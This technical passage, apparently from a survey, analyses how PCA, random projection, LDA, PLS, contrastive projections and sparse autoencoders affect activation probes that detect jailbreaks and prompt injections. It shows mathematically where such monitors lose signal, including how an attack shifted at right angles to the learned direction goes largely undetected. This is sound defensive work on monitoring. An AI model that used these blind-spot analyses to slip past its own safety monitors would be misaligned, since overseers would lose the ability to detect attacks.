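The difference between the methods matters most when a low-variance component carries a real signal. In the example above, ridge keeps only 1% of the weight on a component with a variance of 0.0001. With the same λ and a million examples instead of a thousand, λ/n falls from 0.01 to 0.00001 and ridge keeps 91%. A ridge probe can therefore use a faint signal if it has enough data, whereas a probe restricted to the first 64 components cannot use any signal outside them, however many labelled examples it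 receives. How serious that loss is depends on how well the discarded directions separate the classes.

Overfitting is thus a good reason to penalise a probe, but it does not on its own justify discarding directions. In the comparisons so far, penalised probes on the full activation matched or slightly outperformed compressed ones in most of the tests on machine-generated text, and the toxicity probes showed no significant overfitting without PCA.

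The case for compression is stronger when computing time is the main constraint. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, keeping five components made training 57 times faster for Gemma 2 and 40 times faster for Qwen 2.5. A ridge penalty on the full activation doesn't provide that speedup or reduce the space needed to store activations.

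## The case against keeping only high-variance directions

PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, but a detector relies on directions that separate attacks from benign prompts, and these need not be the ones with the highest variance. Statisticians raised this objection decades before anyone trained probes on language models.

### The warning from regression

Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, discussed a technique that replaces a set of correlated predictors with their principal components and then predicts a number from those. Early authors on the technique mostly judged a component by its association with the number to be predicted. By 1982, several papers and textbooks were advising readers to keep the components with large variance and drop the others. One textbook reasoned that nature is "tricky, but not downright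 mean". Jolliffe called this advice a misconception and gave four counterexamples:

| Subject | Number of predictors | Low-variance components that mattered | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | 9 | 8th | 0.06% |
| Date of monsoon onset | 10 | 10th | under 1% |
| Economics | 6 | 4th and 5th | 0.25% and 0.04% |
| Height of the cloud base | 3 | 3rd | 0.4% |

In the cloud example, air temperature and dew point (the temperature at which the air would be saturated with water vapour) tend to rise and fall together, so their sum varies a lot and their difference varies little. But the height of the clouds depends on humidity, which the difference measures. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73, the last principal component was roughly this difference, and it was easily the most important predictor. The same could happen in a language model if two coordinates both responded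 strongly to a prompt's topic and only the small difference between them depended on whether the prompt was an attack.

Jolliffe suspected that such cases were "rather common in practice", but four chosen examples can't show how common they are. In the two best-known earlier examples, the original analyses found that only high-variance components mattered.

The warning also applies to detectors, because linear discriminant analysis is a special case of regression in which the predicted variable is a class label. Jolliffe makes this connection in the textbook *Principal Component Analysis* (2nd ed., 2002) and cites a remote sensing example with seven spectral bands. The seventh component carried less than 0.1% of the variance but was important for distinguishing types of land cover.

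### How to measure the separation between two classes

To make the argument exact with a simple model, suppose that benign activations are Gaussian with mean μ₀, attack activations are Gaussian with mean μ₁, and both have the same covariance matrix W. (Here W is the within-class covariance, and P is the projection matrix, which the description of PCA called W.) The gap between the means is δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

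A linear probe with weights w produces scores whose class averages are w·δ apart and whose variance within each class is wᵀWw. The score of a random attack minus that of a random benign prompt is also Gaussian, with mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀWw. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero, so

AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀWw)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Bianco, Boente and Pardo-Fernández (2024), in *ROC curve analysis for functional markers*, a paper on medical diagnosis, use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to find the weights that maximise this quantity. With a shared covariance they are w = W⁻¹δ, or any positive multiple of it. Substituting them gives

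Δ² = δᵀW⁻¹δ  and  AUROC = Φ(Δ/√2).

The class separation Δ is the distance between the class means, measured in units of within-class spread. The same paper gives the recall at a false positive rate p as Φ(Δ − z), where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. For a 1% false positive rate, z is 2.33.

| Δ | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
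| 1 | 0.760 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 99.6% |

*Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) explains that, under these assumptions, no non-linear classifier can do better than the best linear one. Δ therefore limits how well any probe can perform, whether linear or non-linear. This limit is for a probe with unlimited training data, and a real probe can overfit and fall well short of it.

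A projection P changes the gap to Pδ and the within-class covariance to PWPᵀ, so the separation that remains is

Δ_P² = (Pδ)ᵀ(PWPᵀ)⁻¹(Pδ).

This can never exceed Δ², since every linear probe on the compressed activation is also a linear probe on the full one. To see what a dropped direction costs, choose axes along which the within-class variation is uncorrelated. If v_j is the within-class variance along axis j and g_j is the gap between the class means along it, then

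Δ² = g₁²/v₁ + g₂²/v₂ + … + g_d²/v_d.

Dropping axis j removes exactly g_j²/v_j. For a gap of a given size, the loss is larger when the variance is smaller.

### A signal that PCA ranks last

In a two-dimensional example, the within-class variance of the activations is 100 along the first direction and 0.01 along the second. The two classes are equally large, and their means differ only along the second direction, by 0.5.

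The second direction has a within-class standard deviation of 0.1, so Δ = 0.5/0.1 = 5 and the best probe has an AUROC of 0.9998. PCA uses the total variance, which includes the gap between the classes and is 0.01 + 0.5²/4 = 0.0725 along the second direction. The first component therefore explains 100/100.0725, or 99.93%, of the variance. Keeping just enough components to explain 99.9% of the variance leaves only the first, and the AUROC falls to 0.5. No classifier trained afterwards can do better than chance, because both classes have the same distribution along that component. A ridge probe trained on both directions with the earlier setting of λ/n = 0.01 would keep 88% of the weight that an unregularized probe puts on the second direction.

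Standardising does not reliably prevent the problem. If the model's two coordinates are the sum and difference of the two quantities in this example, both coordinates have the same variance. Standardising therefore rescales them equally and does not change the directions of the principal components.

In *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture of Two Multivariate Normal Distributions*, Chang (1983) derived the distance between two Gaussian classes for any subset of the principal components and proved that the components with the largest variances need not contain the most information about the classes. In one of Chang's generated datasets, the information was concentrated in the components with the largest and the smallest variances, so keeping only the high-variance components would lose part of it.

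Jolliffe gives the quantity that replaces variance in Chang's analysis. For component k, it is

θ_k = g_k²/λ_k,

where g_k is the gap between the class means along the component and λ_k is its total variance (λ is an eigenvalue again here, not a ridge penalty). A component separates the classes better the larger its θ. In the two-direction example, θ is 0 for the first component and 3.45 for the second. PCA sorts components by λ_k alone, which is the denominator of this fraction.

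The direction with the largest variance can be useless for classification. *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (2021) plots a sample of 100 points from two Gaussian groups in which the first principal component contains no information about the groups. Four projection pursuit methods, which also used no labels, came close to the direction that separates the groups. Projection pursuit can search for directions where the data have an unusual distribution instead of a large variance.

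Language model activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the first component carries over 90% of the variance at five consecutive layers of the small model Pythia-160M, so a rule that keeps 90% of the variance would keep only one component there. Low-variance directions also affect how well a model predicts text. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected GPT-2's activations onto 64 components with about 99% of the variance, and the model's perplexity, which rises as its predictions get worse, went from 47 to 524. That experiment measured only text prediction, though, and a detector may need much less of the information in the activations.

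### Rare attacks in the fitting data

Because PCA uses the total variance, its choice of directions depends on how common attacks are in the data used to fit it. Let π be the share of attacks. The overall mean then lies a fraction π of the way from the benign mean to the attack mean. The attack mean is (1 − π)δ away from it and the benign mean is πδ away on the other side. Weighting the squares of these distances by the class sizes gives π(1 − π)² + (1 − π)π² = π(1 − π), so the total covariance is

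W + π(1 − π)δδᵀ.

Now suppose that attacks shift the activations by 10 along a direction with a within-class variance of 1, so Δ = 10 and the classes are almost perfectly separated. Suppose also that PCA keeps 64 components and that benign prompts have a variance of 5 along each of 64 other directions. PCA will keep the attack direction only if its total variance is above 5.

| Share of attacks in the fitting data | Variance added by the gap | Total variance along the direction | Does PCA keep it? |
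|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 26 | Yes |
| 10% | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.99 | No |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | No |

The separation is the same in every row, but PCA keeps the direction only if attacks make up more than about 4.2% of the data. A team might fit PCA on ordinary traffic because unlabelled traffic is plentiful, and attacks would probably make up a much smaller share of that sample.

A balanced training set reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If half of the examples are attacks, split equally among 20 kinds, each kind makes up only 2.5% of the data. A kind that shifts activations by 10 along its own direction adds 0.025 × 0.975 × 100, or about 2.4, to the variance there, so PCA would drop that direction too.

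An experiment on images shows the effect when the fitting data contain no positive examples at all. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features for Anomaly Detection*, wanted to find defects in photographs of objects and textures. They took activations from EfficientNet-B4, a network trained to classify ordinary photographs, and fitted a Gaussian to those of defect-free images. The detector flagged images at a large Mahalanobis distance from this Gaussian. They then applied PCA to the defect-free activations and kept either the components with the most variance or those with the least:

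| Components kept | AUROC, averaged over 15 image categories |
|---|---|
| All | 0.948 |
| Highest-variance components, with 99% of the variance | 0.896 |
| Highest-variance components, with 95% of the variance | 0.822 |
| Lowest-variance components, with 1% of the variance | 0.956 |

The directions holding the last 1% of the variance matched the full activation, while those holding the first 99% did not. Rippel and colleagues explain that features that reveal a defect need not vary much among defect-free images. An attack could likewise push a language model's activations in a direction that ordinary prompts hardly use, but this experiment cannot show this. The experiment also used an anomaly detector, which learns without labelled positives, whereas most probes are trained with them.

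In the same study, keeping the low-variance components also raised the false positive rate. The researchers used the fitted Gaussian to set a threshold for a smaller network, EfficientNet-B0, aiming for a false positive rate of 4.6%. The actual rate was 10.1% with the highest-variance components, 19.3% with all of them and 29.8% with only the lowest-variance ones. Recall also rose, from 71% to 84% and 89%. One likely reason is that sample estimates of small variances tend to be too low, a bias Jolliffe describes, so a detector that divides by them exaggerates distances along those directions.

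### Random projection loses separation in a different way

Random projection does not favour high-variance directions, but it has a different weakness when the gap between classes is small compared with the total noise.

Suppose an activation has 4,096 dimensions, each with within-class variance σ², and the class means are 5σ apart, so Δ = 5. If we project it onto 64 random orthogonal directions, the noise in each new coordinate still has variance σ², but the projection keeps on average only 64/4,096 of the squared length of δ, the gap between the class means. The expected Δ² therefore falls by a factor of 64, from 25 to 0.39, and Δ falls to about 0.63.

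| Dimensions kept | Δ | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 5 | 0.9998 | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 2.5 | 0.961 | 57% |
| 256 | 1.25 | 0.812 | 14% |
| 64 | 0.63 | 0.671 | 4% |

This is consistent with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which concerns distances between individual points. The expected squared distance between two activations is 2 × 4,096σ² = 8,192σ² if they come from the same class and 8,217σ², only 0.3% more, if they come from different classes. A projection to 64 dimensions distorts a typical squared distance by about 18%, so it can preserve distances reasonably well and still obscure the difference between the classes. Multiplying the projected vectors by 8 to restore their original lengths doesn't change Δ, because it scales the gap and the noise equally.

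Random projection has stronger guarantees for classes that are further apart. In *Experiments with Random Projection*, Dasgupta (2013) measures the gap between two clusters in units of σ√d, the typical distance of a point from its cluster's centre in d dimensions. Random projection approximately preserves separation in these units. In the example above, the classes are only about 0.08 (5/64) units apart, both before and after projection. But Δ equals this number multiplied by the square root of the number of dimensions, so projecting to fewer dimensions shrinks it from 5 to 0.63. For this reason, Dasgupta counts a gap confined to a single coordinate as poor separation in high dimensions, while noting that it might still be possible to tell the clusters apart.

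Random projection works better when many coordinates each carry some of the evidence. Dasgupta fitted ten Gaussians to 9,709 images of handwritten digits, each with 256 dimensions, and found that the Gaussians were 0.63 units apart. If the noise were equal in all directions, Δ would be about 10, and projecting to 40 dimensions would reduce it to about 4.

PCA and random projection therefore fail on different data. If the noise is equal in every direction and the classes are the same size, the gap between the classes in the 4,096-dimensional example raises the variance along its direction from σ² to 7.25σ². Given enough data, PCA would rank that direction first and could keep nearly all the separation in one component. Dasgupta also generated five clusters in 100 dimensions whose standard deviations differed by a factor of 1,000 between directions. When both methods kept ten dimensions, PCA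 almost merged the clusters into one, while random projection preserved their separation, measured in the units above.

### The reply from supporters of PCA

Supporters of PCA can accept all of this mathematics, because the worked examples only prove that a loss is possible. PCA does no harm when the gap between classes is itself a large source of variance. For a gap along a single direction with within-class variance v, the total variance is

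v × (1 + π(1 − π)Δ²).

With classes of equal size and Δ = 5, the total variance along the direction is 7.25v. PCA then drops the direction only if its within-class variance is less than about a seventh of the variance at the cut-off. If attacks make up 1% of the data, the total variance is only 1.25v, so the gap between the classes does little to keep PCA from dropping the direction.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect high-variance components to be useful more often than not. *On Principal Components and Regression* (Artemiou and Li, 2009) gives a probabilistic explanation for why the quantity to be predicted often correlates strongly with the leading components. *Predictive power of principal components for single-index model and sufficient dimension reduction* extends the result beyond linear regression. To see why it holds in the linear case, suppose a quantity y is a weighted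 sum of the components plus noise, and the weights are unrelated to the variances. The correlation between y and a component is proportional to the component's weight times its standard deviation, so components with more variance tend to correlate more strongly with y.

This reasoning depends on y being a function of the activations with weights of similar size. For an attack detector, one could equally suppose that the attack comes first and shifts the activations by a vector δ. If the direction of δ is unrelated to the variances, each g_j² has the same expected size, so the terms g_j²/v_j are on average largest where the variance is smallest. The same assumption of random orientation then favours the low-variance directions. We cannot tell from theory alone which description fits jailbreaks or prompt injections better.

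In some text data, the leading principal components do carry much of the information a classifier needs, as supporters of PCA expect. Ressel and Gardi (2025), in *Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification*, predicted salary categories from job descriptions, which they represented as averages of 300-dimensional word vectors. Removing the leading components significantly reduced a logistic regression's accuracy. When they kept only the leading components, accuracy rose quickly over the first ten and slowly after that, but never exceeded the 59.2% achieved with the uncompressed vectors. This experiment did not use a language model's hidden states, and salaries may relate to broad topics that account for much of the variance.

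The formula for Δ also assumes that both classes have the same covariance, so it leaves out one kind of signal that PCA can preserve. Attacks might differ from benign prompts in how their activations vary, even if the averages are identical. Lartigue and Mukherjee (2022), in *On unsupervised projections and second order signals*, compared PCA with random projection on more than a hundred thousand settings of this kind and found that PCA generally kept more of the difference between the classes. A linear probe could not use this difference, but a Gaussian detector with a separate covariance for each class could.

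Whether PCA discards a useful signal is therefore something to measure for each model, layer and kind of attack. The values of θ offer a way to do this. They add up across components, and a total of Θ over the kept components corresponds to a separation of

Δ² = Θ / (1 − π(1 − π)Θ).

A designer could compare this with the separation over all components, but the estimates are unreliable when labelled examples are scarce. With 500 examples of each class, a probe on all 999 components can fit even random labels perfectly, and Θ reaches its maximum of 4. Jolliffe describes a significance test for individual components, but at the 5% level about 50 of the 999 would pass by chance. A more reliable check is to train one penalised probe on the full activation and another on the compressed one, then compare them on held-out examples at the false positive rate the detector will use.

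## The case for a reduction learned from labels

PCA and random projection determine their directions without using labels that mark which activations came from attacks. Anyone training a probe already has those labels, because the probe needs them. Some researchers therefore accept compression but want to use the labels to choose the subspace.

Let y be the label, 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign prompt, and let w be a direction of length 1. PCA and two classical supervised methods differ in what they look for in the projected activation w·h:

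| Method | Quantity that the first direction maximises |
|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Var(w·h) |
| Partial least squares | Var(w·h) × Corr(w·h, y)² |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Corr(w·h, y)² |

Linear discriminant analysis does not rank directions by variance, so a direction with a variance of 0.0001 can come first if it separates the classes well. Partial least squares ranks directions by both their variance and their correlation with the label.

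### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) dates from the 1930s and works with any number of classes:

1. Compute the average activation of each class.
2. Compute the within-class covariance W, which describes how activations scatter around the average of their own class.
3. Compute the between-class covariance B, which describes how the class averages scatter around the overall average.
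4. Find the direction w with the largest ratio wᵀBw / wᵀWw.
5. Repeat step 4 for further directions, requiring each new score to be uncorrelated within classes with the earlier ones.

With m classes this gives at most m − 1 useful directions, because the m class averages span at most m − 1 dimensions once the overall average is subtracted. With two classes, the only useful direction is W⁻¹δ, where δ is again the difference between the class averages.

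If the within-class noise is equal in all directions, W is σ² times the identity matrix, so W⁻¹δ points the same way as δ and LDA gives the difference-of-means direction. Otherwise, LDA first rescales the space to make the noise equal in all directions and then takes the difference of means.

The rescaling can matter a great deal. For example, two directions might have within-class variances of 100 and 0.01, with class averages that differ by 1 along the noisy direction and by 0.5 along the quiet one. The difference of means uses the labels but doesn't account for noise, so it gives the noisy direction twice the weight of the quiet one, and its separation Δ is only 0.12. LDA uses the labels and accounts for noise, so it gives the quiet direction 5,000 times the weight of the noisy one and reaches a Δ of 5.

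LDA needs the inverse of W, so it runs into the same problem as the Gaussian detectors when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The ratio in step 4 can then become infinite along a direction that is worthless on new prompts. The usual remedy is a form of shrinkage that replaces W with W + γI, adding a constant γ to the variance in every direction. As γ grows, LDA turns into the difference of means:

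| γ | Separation Δ in the example | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.9998 |
| 0.01 | 5.00 | 0.9998 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.950 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.604 |
| Infinite (difference of means) | 0.12 | 0.535 |

A large γ protects against overfitting but hides signals in quiet directions, so the designer has to choose it with held-out labels.

Labels help much less if they are used only to choose the pairs of activations for PCA. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tried a method that takes the first principal component of the differences between pairs of activations. Restricting the pairs to one example from each class brought little or no improvement over using all pairs. This may be because the restriction only doubles the weight of the difference between the class means, so a direction with high variance within the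 classes can still be the first component. For two equally large classes with the same covariance W and means that differ by δ, the differences between random pairs have covariance 2W + ½δδᵀ. If each pair contains one example of each class, in random order, the covariance is 2W + δδᵀ.

### What the reduction adds to a linear probe

For two classes with a shared covariance, the direction W⁻¹δ reaches the full separation Δ, so LDA reduces each activation to a single number without loss. That number is already the score of a linear classifier, which needs only a threshold. A probe trained on the full activation with squared error and a ridge penalty λ has weights proportional to (W + (λ/n)I)⁻¹δ, which is the LDA direction with γ = λ/n. In this setting, reducing with LDA and then classifying is therefore equivalent to training an ordinary ridge probe.

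A supervised reduction can help when one direction is not enough. In the earlier example, PCA dropped the directions of 20 equally common kinds of attack, each of which shifts the activations by 10 along its own direction, with a within-class variance of 1. If each attack is labelled by kind, LDA has 21 classes and keeps all 20 directions. If the only labels are "attack" and "benign", LDA returns one direction, which weights the 20 equally.

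The single direction adds up the noise of all 20 coordinates. Any attack raises the score by 10, but the standard deviation of the score is √20, or about 4.5, so at a false positive rate of 1% the detector catches only 46% of attacks. A detector that uses the 20 coordinates separately can flag a prompt when any one of them is more than 3.3 standard deviations above its benign average. This catches practically every attack, also with a false positive rate of about 1%. The reduction helps here because the classifier that follows it is not linear, but it requires someone to label the kinds of attack and collect enough examples of each.

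There are also practical reasons to keep several supervised directions. Nearest-neighbour and Gaussian detectors need a space in which distances are meaningful, and more than one detector can use the same short vector. None of these reasons applies to a team that wants one linear probe for one well-defined class of attack.

### Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) builds its directions one at a time and never needs to invert a covariance matrix:

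1. Centre the activations and the labels.
2. Compute the covariance of each coordinate with the label. These covariances form the first direction.
3. Project every activation onto this direction to get one score per example.
4. Predict each coordinate from the score by simple regression, and subtract the prediction.
5. Repeat from step 2 on what is left, until there are k scores.

For a yes-or-no label, the covariances in step 2 are proportional to δ, so the first PLS direction is the difference of means. It has the same weakness in the example with noise variances of 100 and 0.01, where one component gives a Δ of 0.12. Subtracting the first score exposes the low-noise direction, and two components recover the full separation of 5. With thousands of dimensions, full recovery may take many more components.

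PLS thus lies between PCA and LDA. Its first few directions tend to have high variance, which gives some protection against fitting noise when labels are scarce, and later directions can capture faint signals that PCA would rank low. The number of components, k, controls regularisation, much as the strength of a penalty would. If k is large enough, a linear regression on the PLS scores becomes identical to an unpenalised regression on the full activation, and overfits just as much.

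### Contrastive projections

A contrastive projection is a matrix or small neural network trained to bring examples of the same class together and push examples of different classes apart. Training uses gradient descent on comparisons between examples and, unlike LDA, assumes nothing about the shape of the classes.

One common form of the comparison involves three examples: an anchor A, an example C that should end up near it, and an example B that should not. For a detector, A and C could be two jailbreaks and B a harmless prompt. The loss for the triple is

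max(0, cos(A, B) − cos(A, C) + m),

where cos is the cosine similarity after projection and m is a margin. If the two similarities are 0.98 and 0.93 and the margin is 0.10, the loss is 0.15, and training adjusts the projection to lower it. Once C is closer to A than B is by at least the margin, the loss is zero and the triple has no further influence.

Hua and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to jailbreaks of models that accept both images and text. Their method, Representational Contrastive Scoring, trains a lightweight projection of the model's activations to separate benign from malicious inputs. It then compares a new input's distance from the benign examples with its distance from the malicious ones. One version uses Mahalanobis distance, and the other uses the distance to the nearest stored examples.

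Detectors trained only on benign inputs flag anything unfamiliar. Comparing an input's distance from benign examples with its distance from malicious ones addresses this problem. Suppose a harmless question on a new topic lies 9 units from the benign examples and 12 from the malicious ones. A detector that uses only the first distance may raise an alarm, but the difference, 9 − 12 = −3, correctly places the question on the benign side.

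The clearest demonstration that labels can help a reduction keep a signal that label-free reductions lose comes from text search. It used no probes, only text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model produces to represent whole passages. In *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration*, Karim (2026) built about 300 triples in each of law, medicine, patents and finance. Each triple has a statement, a near-copy with the meaning changed, and a faithful paraphrase. In one, the statement contains "500 mg twice daily" and the near-copy contains "5000 mg". With the full embeddings of 1,024 numbers, a search for the statement among about 5,000 texts returned the near-copy in the top ten in 81 to 100% of cases.

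When PCA or a random projection reduced the embeddings to 11 or 32 numbers, the near-copy still ranked in the top ten in 53 to 97% of cases. A projection trained with the loss above, plus a term that preserves the similarities between other texts, removed the near-copy from the top ten in every case and kept the paraphrase there in at least 93%. However, this comparison favors the trained projection because Karim tested it on the same triples it was trained on. On the near-copies of another field, the trained projections still left 30 to 85% in the top ten, a smaller share than with the full embeddings.

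### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts by making the activation longer. It converts a few thousand numbers into tens of thousands or even a million, almost all of them zero, and the labels then pick a few of these for the probe. The entries of the long vector are called latents. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, write the usual training objective as the average of

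‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z),

where z holds the latents, the columns of D are the dictionary of directions, b is a constant vector and Ω(z) penalises the use of many latents at once. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one recognisable concept, so that a probe needs only a handful.

The SAE is trained without labels in this first stage. Because its objective rewards accurate reconstruction, it shares PCA's bias against low-variance directions. It may have no latent for a faint sign of an attack, in which case later selection among the latents can't find one.

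The standard way to select latents is to average each one separately over the positive and negative examples, and keep those whose two averages differ most. Tyagi and Heimersheim do this in their work on very small training sets. When there is only one positive example, the positive average is just that example, so latents for its topic can rank as high as latents for the behaviour of interest. The rule also ignores how noisy a latent is, as the difference of means does. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* instead uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a latent is active reduces uncertainty about the label.

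Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the broadest comparison with dense probes, which read the activation itself. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting spam to judging grammar, and used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Their SAEs had between 16,000 and a million latents, from which they selected 16 or 128 using the labels. The dense methods were logistic regression with a ridge penalty, unpenalised logistic regression on up to 100 principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network.

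To imitate a practitioner's choice, they picked the method with the best validation score for each task and measured its AUROC on test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain with fewer examples, unbalanced classes or randomly flipped labels. The main results also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

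Among the dense methods, logistic regression on the full activation most often performed best. The alternatives included PCA with a tuned number of components, so on most tasks penalizing all directions worked at least as well as keeping only the first 100 components. This fits the evidence from machine-generated text, where the ridge penalty also made compression unnecessary. Probes improved when SAEs allowed more active latents and when more latents were selected, which suggests that the strongest restrictions discarded useful information.

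### Why studies of SAE probes disagree

Tillman and Mossing, both at OpenAI, reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied a snapshot of GPT-4o, so theirs is one of the few results on a large commercial model. They trained probes to detect harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, and to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The SAE had about 512,000 latents and kept the 64 largest for each token during training. For the probes, they took the maximum of each latent over all tokens and used the labels to select 1,000 latents. These probes generally beat probes on the raw activation of the last token, except on sentiment when there were few labels.

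Most of the advantage seems to come from pooling. An SAE latent is zero most of the time, so its maximum over a passage shows whether a concept appeared anywhere in it. The coordinates of a raw activation don't have this kind of meaning, and taking their maximum made raw probes worse. On sentiment, where the last token's activation probably summarizes the review, an SAE probe on that token alone did better than one that took the maximum over all tokens.

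Kantamneni and colleagues had tested the same explanation on a random sample of their tasks. They gave the dense probes a comparable way to use the whole text, attention pooling:

| SAE probes available | Dense probes available | Share of tasks on which an SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum | Last token or attention pooling | 8.7% |

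Pooling raised the SAE probes' share of wins roughly ninefold, but comparing them with a fairer baseline cut that share by more than half. Tillman and Mossing compared their SAE probes with raw-activation probes that used the last token, or a maximum or mean over tokens, none of which learns which tokens matter. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against attributing all the disagreement in this literature to baselines, since the studies also differ in model, data, latent selection and classifier.

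The SAE step can also destroy information. Keeping 64 latents out of 512,000 sets almost everything to zero, so Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on the values before this cut. On sentiment, such a probe on the last token was competitive with a probe on the raw activation. This is unsurprising, because each latent before the cut is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, so the probe is still linear in the original activation. When they took the maximum over tokens, the values before and after the cut worked equally well. Pooling probably makes up for the loss because a relevant latent only has to be kept at one token.

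Synthetic data allow a cleaner test, since the researcher knows which features generated each activation. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trained logistic-regression probes to detect the 4,096 most frequent features in two million artificial activations. The probes' average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The probes had far more labels than most safety teams will have, but the gap shows that the SAE lost information that was linearly available in the activation.

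Probes that read only a few latents can be less affected by wrong labels, an advantage that average scores don't show. CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, contains many such labels. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences with wrong labels, a single SAE latent agreed with the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and both did considerably better than logistic regression on the full activation. A classifier with one input has little room to learn the annotators' mistakes. Safety labels are often noisy too, although SAE probes showed no such benefit when the researchers flipped labels at random.

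The compute needed to train an SAE also counts against using one for compression. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on 136 billion tokens and fine-tuned it on another 7.7 billion. When labels were scarce, a simpler method worked better. They appended a question to the text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained an ordinary probe on the last token's activation. This method requires extra computation for every input but no SAE.

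### Overfitting and unstable projections

A reduction that learns from labels can overfit before the classifier is trained. A linear projection from 4,096 numbers to 64 has 262,144 adjustable weights, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. PCA produces a matrix of the same size but doesn't use the labels to fit it. Karim's larger projections had 32,768 weights and were trained on about 300 triples, so perfect results on those triples are weak evidence of how well the projections would work on new ones.

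Selecting SAE latents carries a similar risk, even though it involves no gradient descent. If 131,000 latents were Gaussian noise, independent of each other and of the label, then with 50 positive and 50 negative examples the largest difference between class means would typically be 0.9 standard deviations. The latent with that difference would have an AUROC of about 0.74 on those 100 examples and 0.5 on new ones. The selection therefore has to use only the training data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* repeats it for every fold of its cross-validation.

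The same caution applies to detectors that measure distances after a trained projection. Training pulls the examples of each class closer together than new examples will be. A Gaussian fitted to these training examples therefore has too small a spread, and ordinary benign prompts appear suspiciously far from it. Fitting the Gaussian and the threshold on labelled examples not used to train the projection avoids this, but leaves fewer examples for training.

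Contrastive projections can also change from one training run to the next. PCA, LDA and PLS return the same subspace whenever they receive the same data. Gradient descent starts from random weights and processes examples in random order, and several projections may fit the training set equally well. Karim trained two projections on the legal triples, one to 11 numbers and one to 32. Both kept every legal near-copy out of the top ten, but they behaved differently elsewhere:

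| Near-copies left in the top ten | Projection to 11 numbers | Projection to 32 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal (training triples) | 0% | 0% |
| Medical | 55% | 72% |
| Patent | 30% | 41% |
| Financial | 44% | 56% |

The two used the same seed but differed in size and training history, so the table does not measure the effect of the seed. It does show that projections can perform perfectly on the training triples and still behave differently on other texts. A detector's designer can check for such differences by training with several seeds and comparing the results on data from a different source.

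### Directions that no labelled example needed

A supervised reduction can drop any direction that did not help with the labelled examples. One task used by Kantamneni and colleagues was to recognise whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The latent they selected using the labels did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when they translated the test sentences into French. The latent responded to the English phrase but not to the French one, which the English training data could not have revealed.

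They tested eight tasks with shifts of this kind, and logistic regression on the full activation often generalised better than the SAE probe. Removing latents that a language model judged irrelevant recovered only a small part of the loss. Tillman and Mossing found a milder version of the problem. They trained probes on English passages or on one type of input and tested them on the other. In two of four comparisons, the SAE probes generalised worse than plain last-token probes that had the same accuracy on familiar data.

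The formula for LDA shows how large the blind spot can be. If a new kind of attack shifts the average activation by δ_new, the separation along the old discriminant direction is

δᵀW⁻¹δ_new / Δ.

A discriminant direction learned from one attack captures no separation for a new attack whose shift is at right angles to the first attack's shift after whitening, however large the new shift is. Suppose the new attack has a separation of 10 in the full 4,096-dimensional space and its shift has a random direction after whitening. A single discriminant direction then typically captures a separation of about 10/√4,096, or 0.16. A reduction to 20 directions captures about 0.7, still too little to detect much at a low false positive rate.

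An uncompressed linear probe shares this weakness, because it also reads a single direction. By contrast, detectors that measure distance from benign data in every direction of the full activation can pick up a shift that no labelled attack has produced. But they also raise more false alarms on harmless, unfamiliar inputs, which is the problem Hua and colleagues set out to solve with labels.

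## Where the signals a detector needs lie in the variance spectrum

Theory alone cannot settle whether the difference between attacks and benign prompts lies mainly in the components that PCA keeps. In the ablations where truncation made little difference, those components evidently held enough of the signal, but these ablations covered only a handful of tasks. Five studies from 2024 to 2026 looked more directly at where signals lie, but none tested an attack detector. They used reviews and news stories, word pairs, multiple-choice answers, factual statements and openly harmful requests, so they are evidence about detectors only to the extent that attacks produce similar signals.

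### A first component produced by a few huge values

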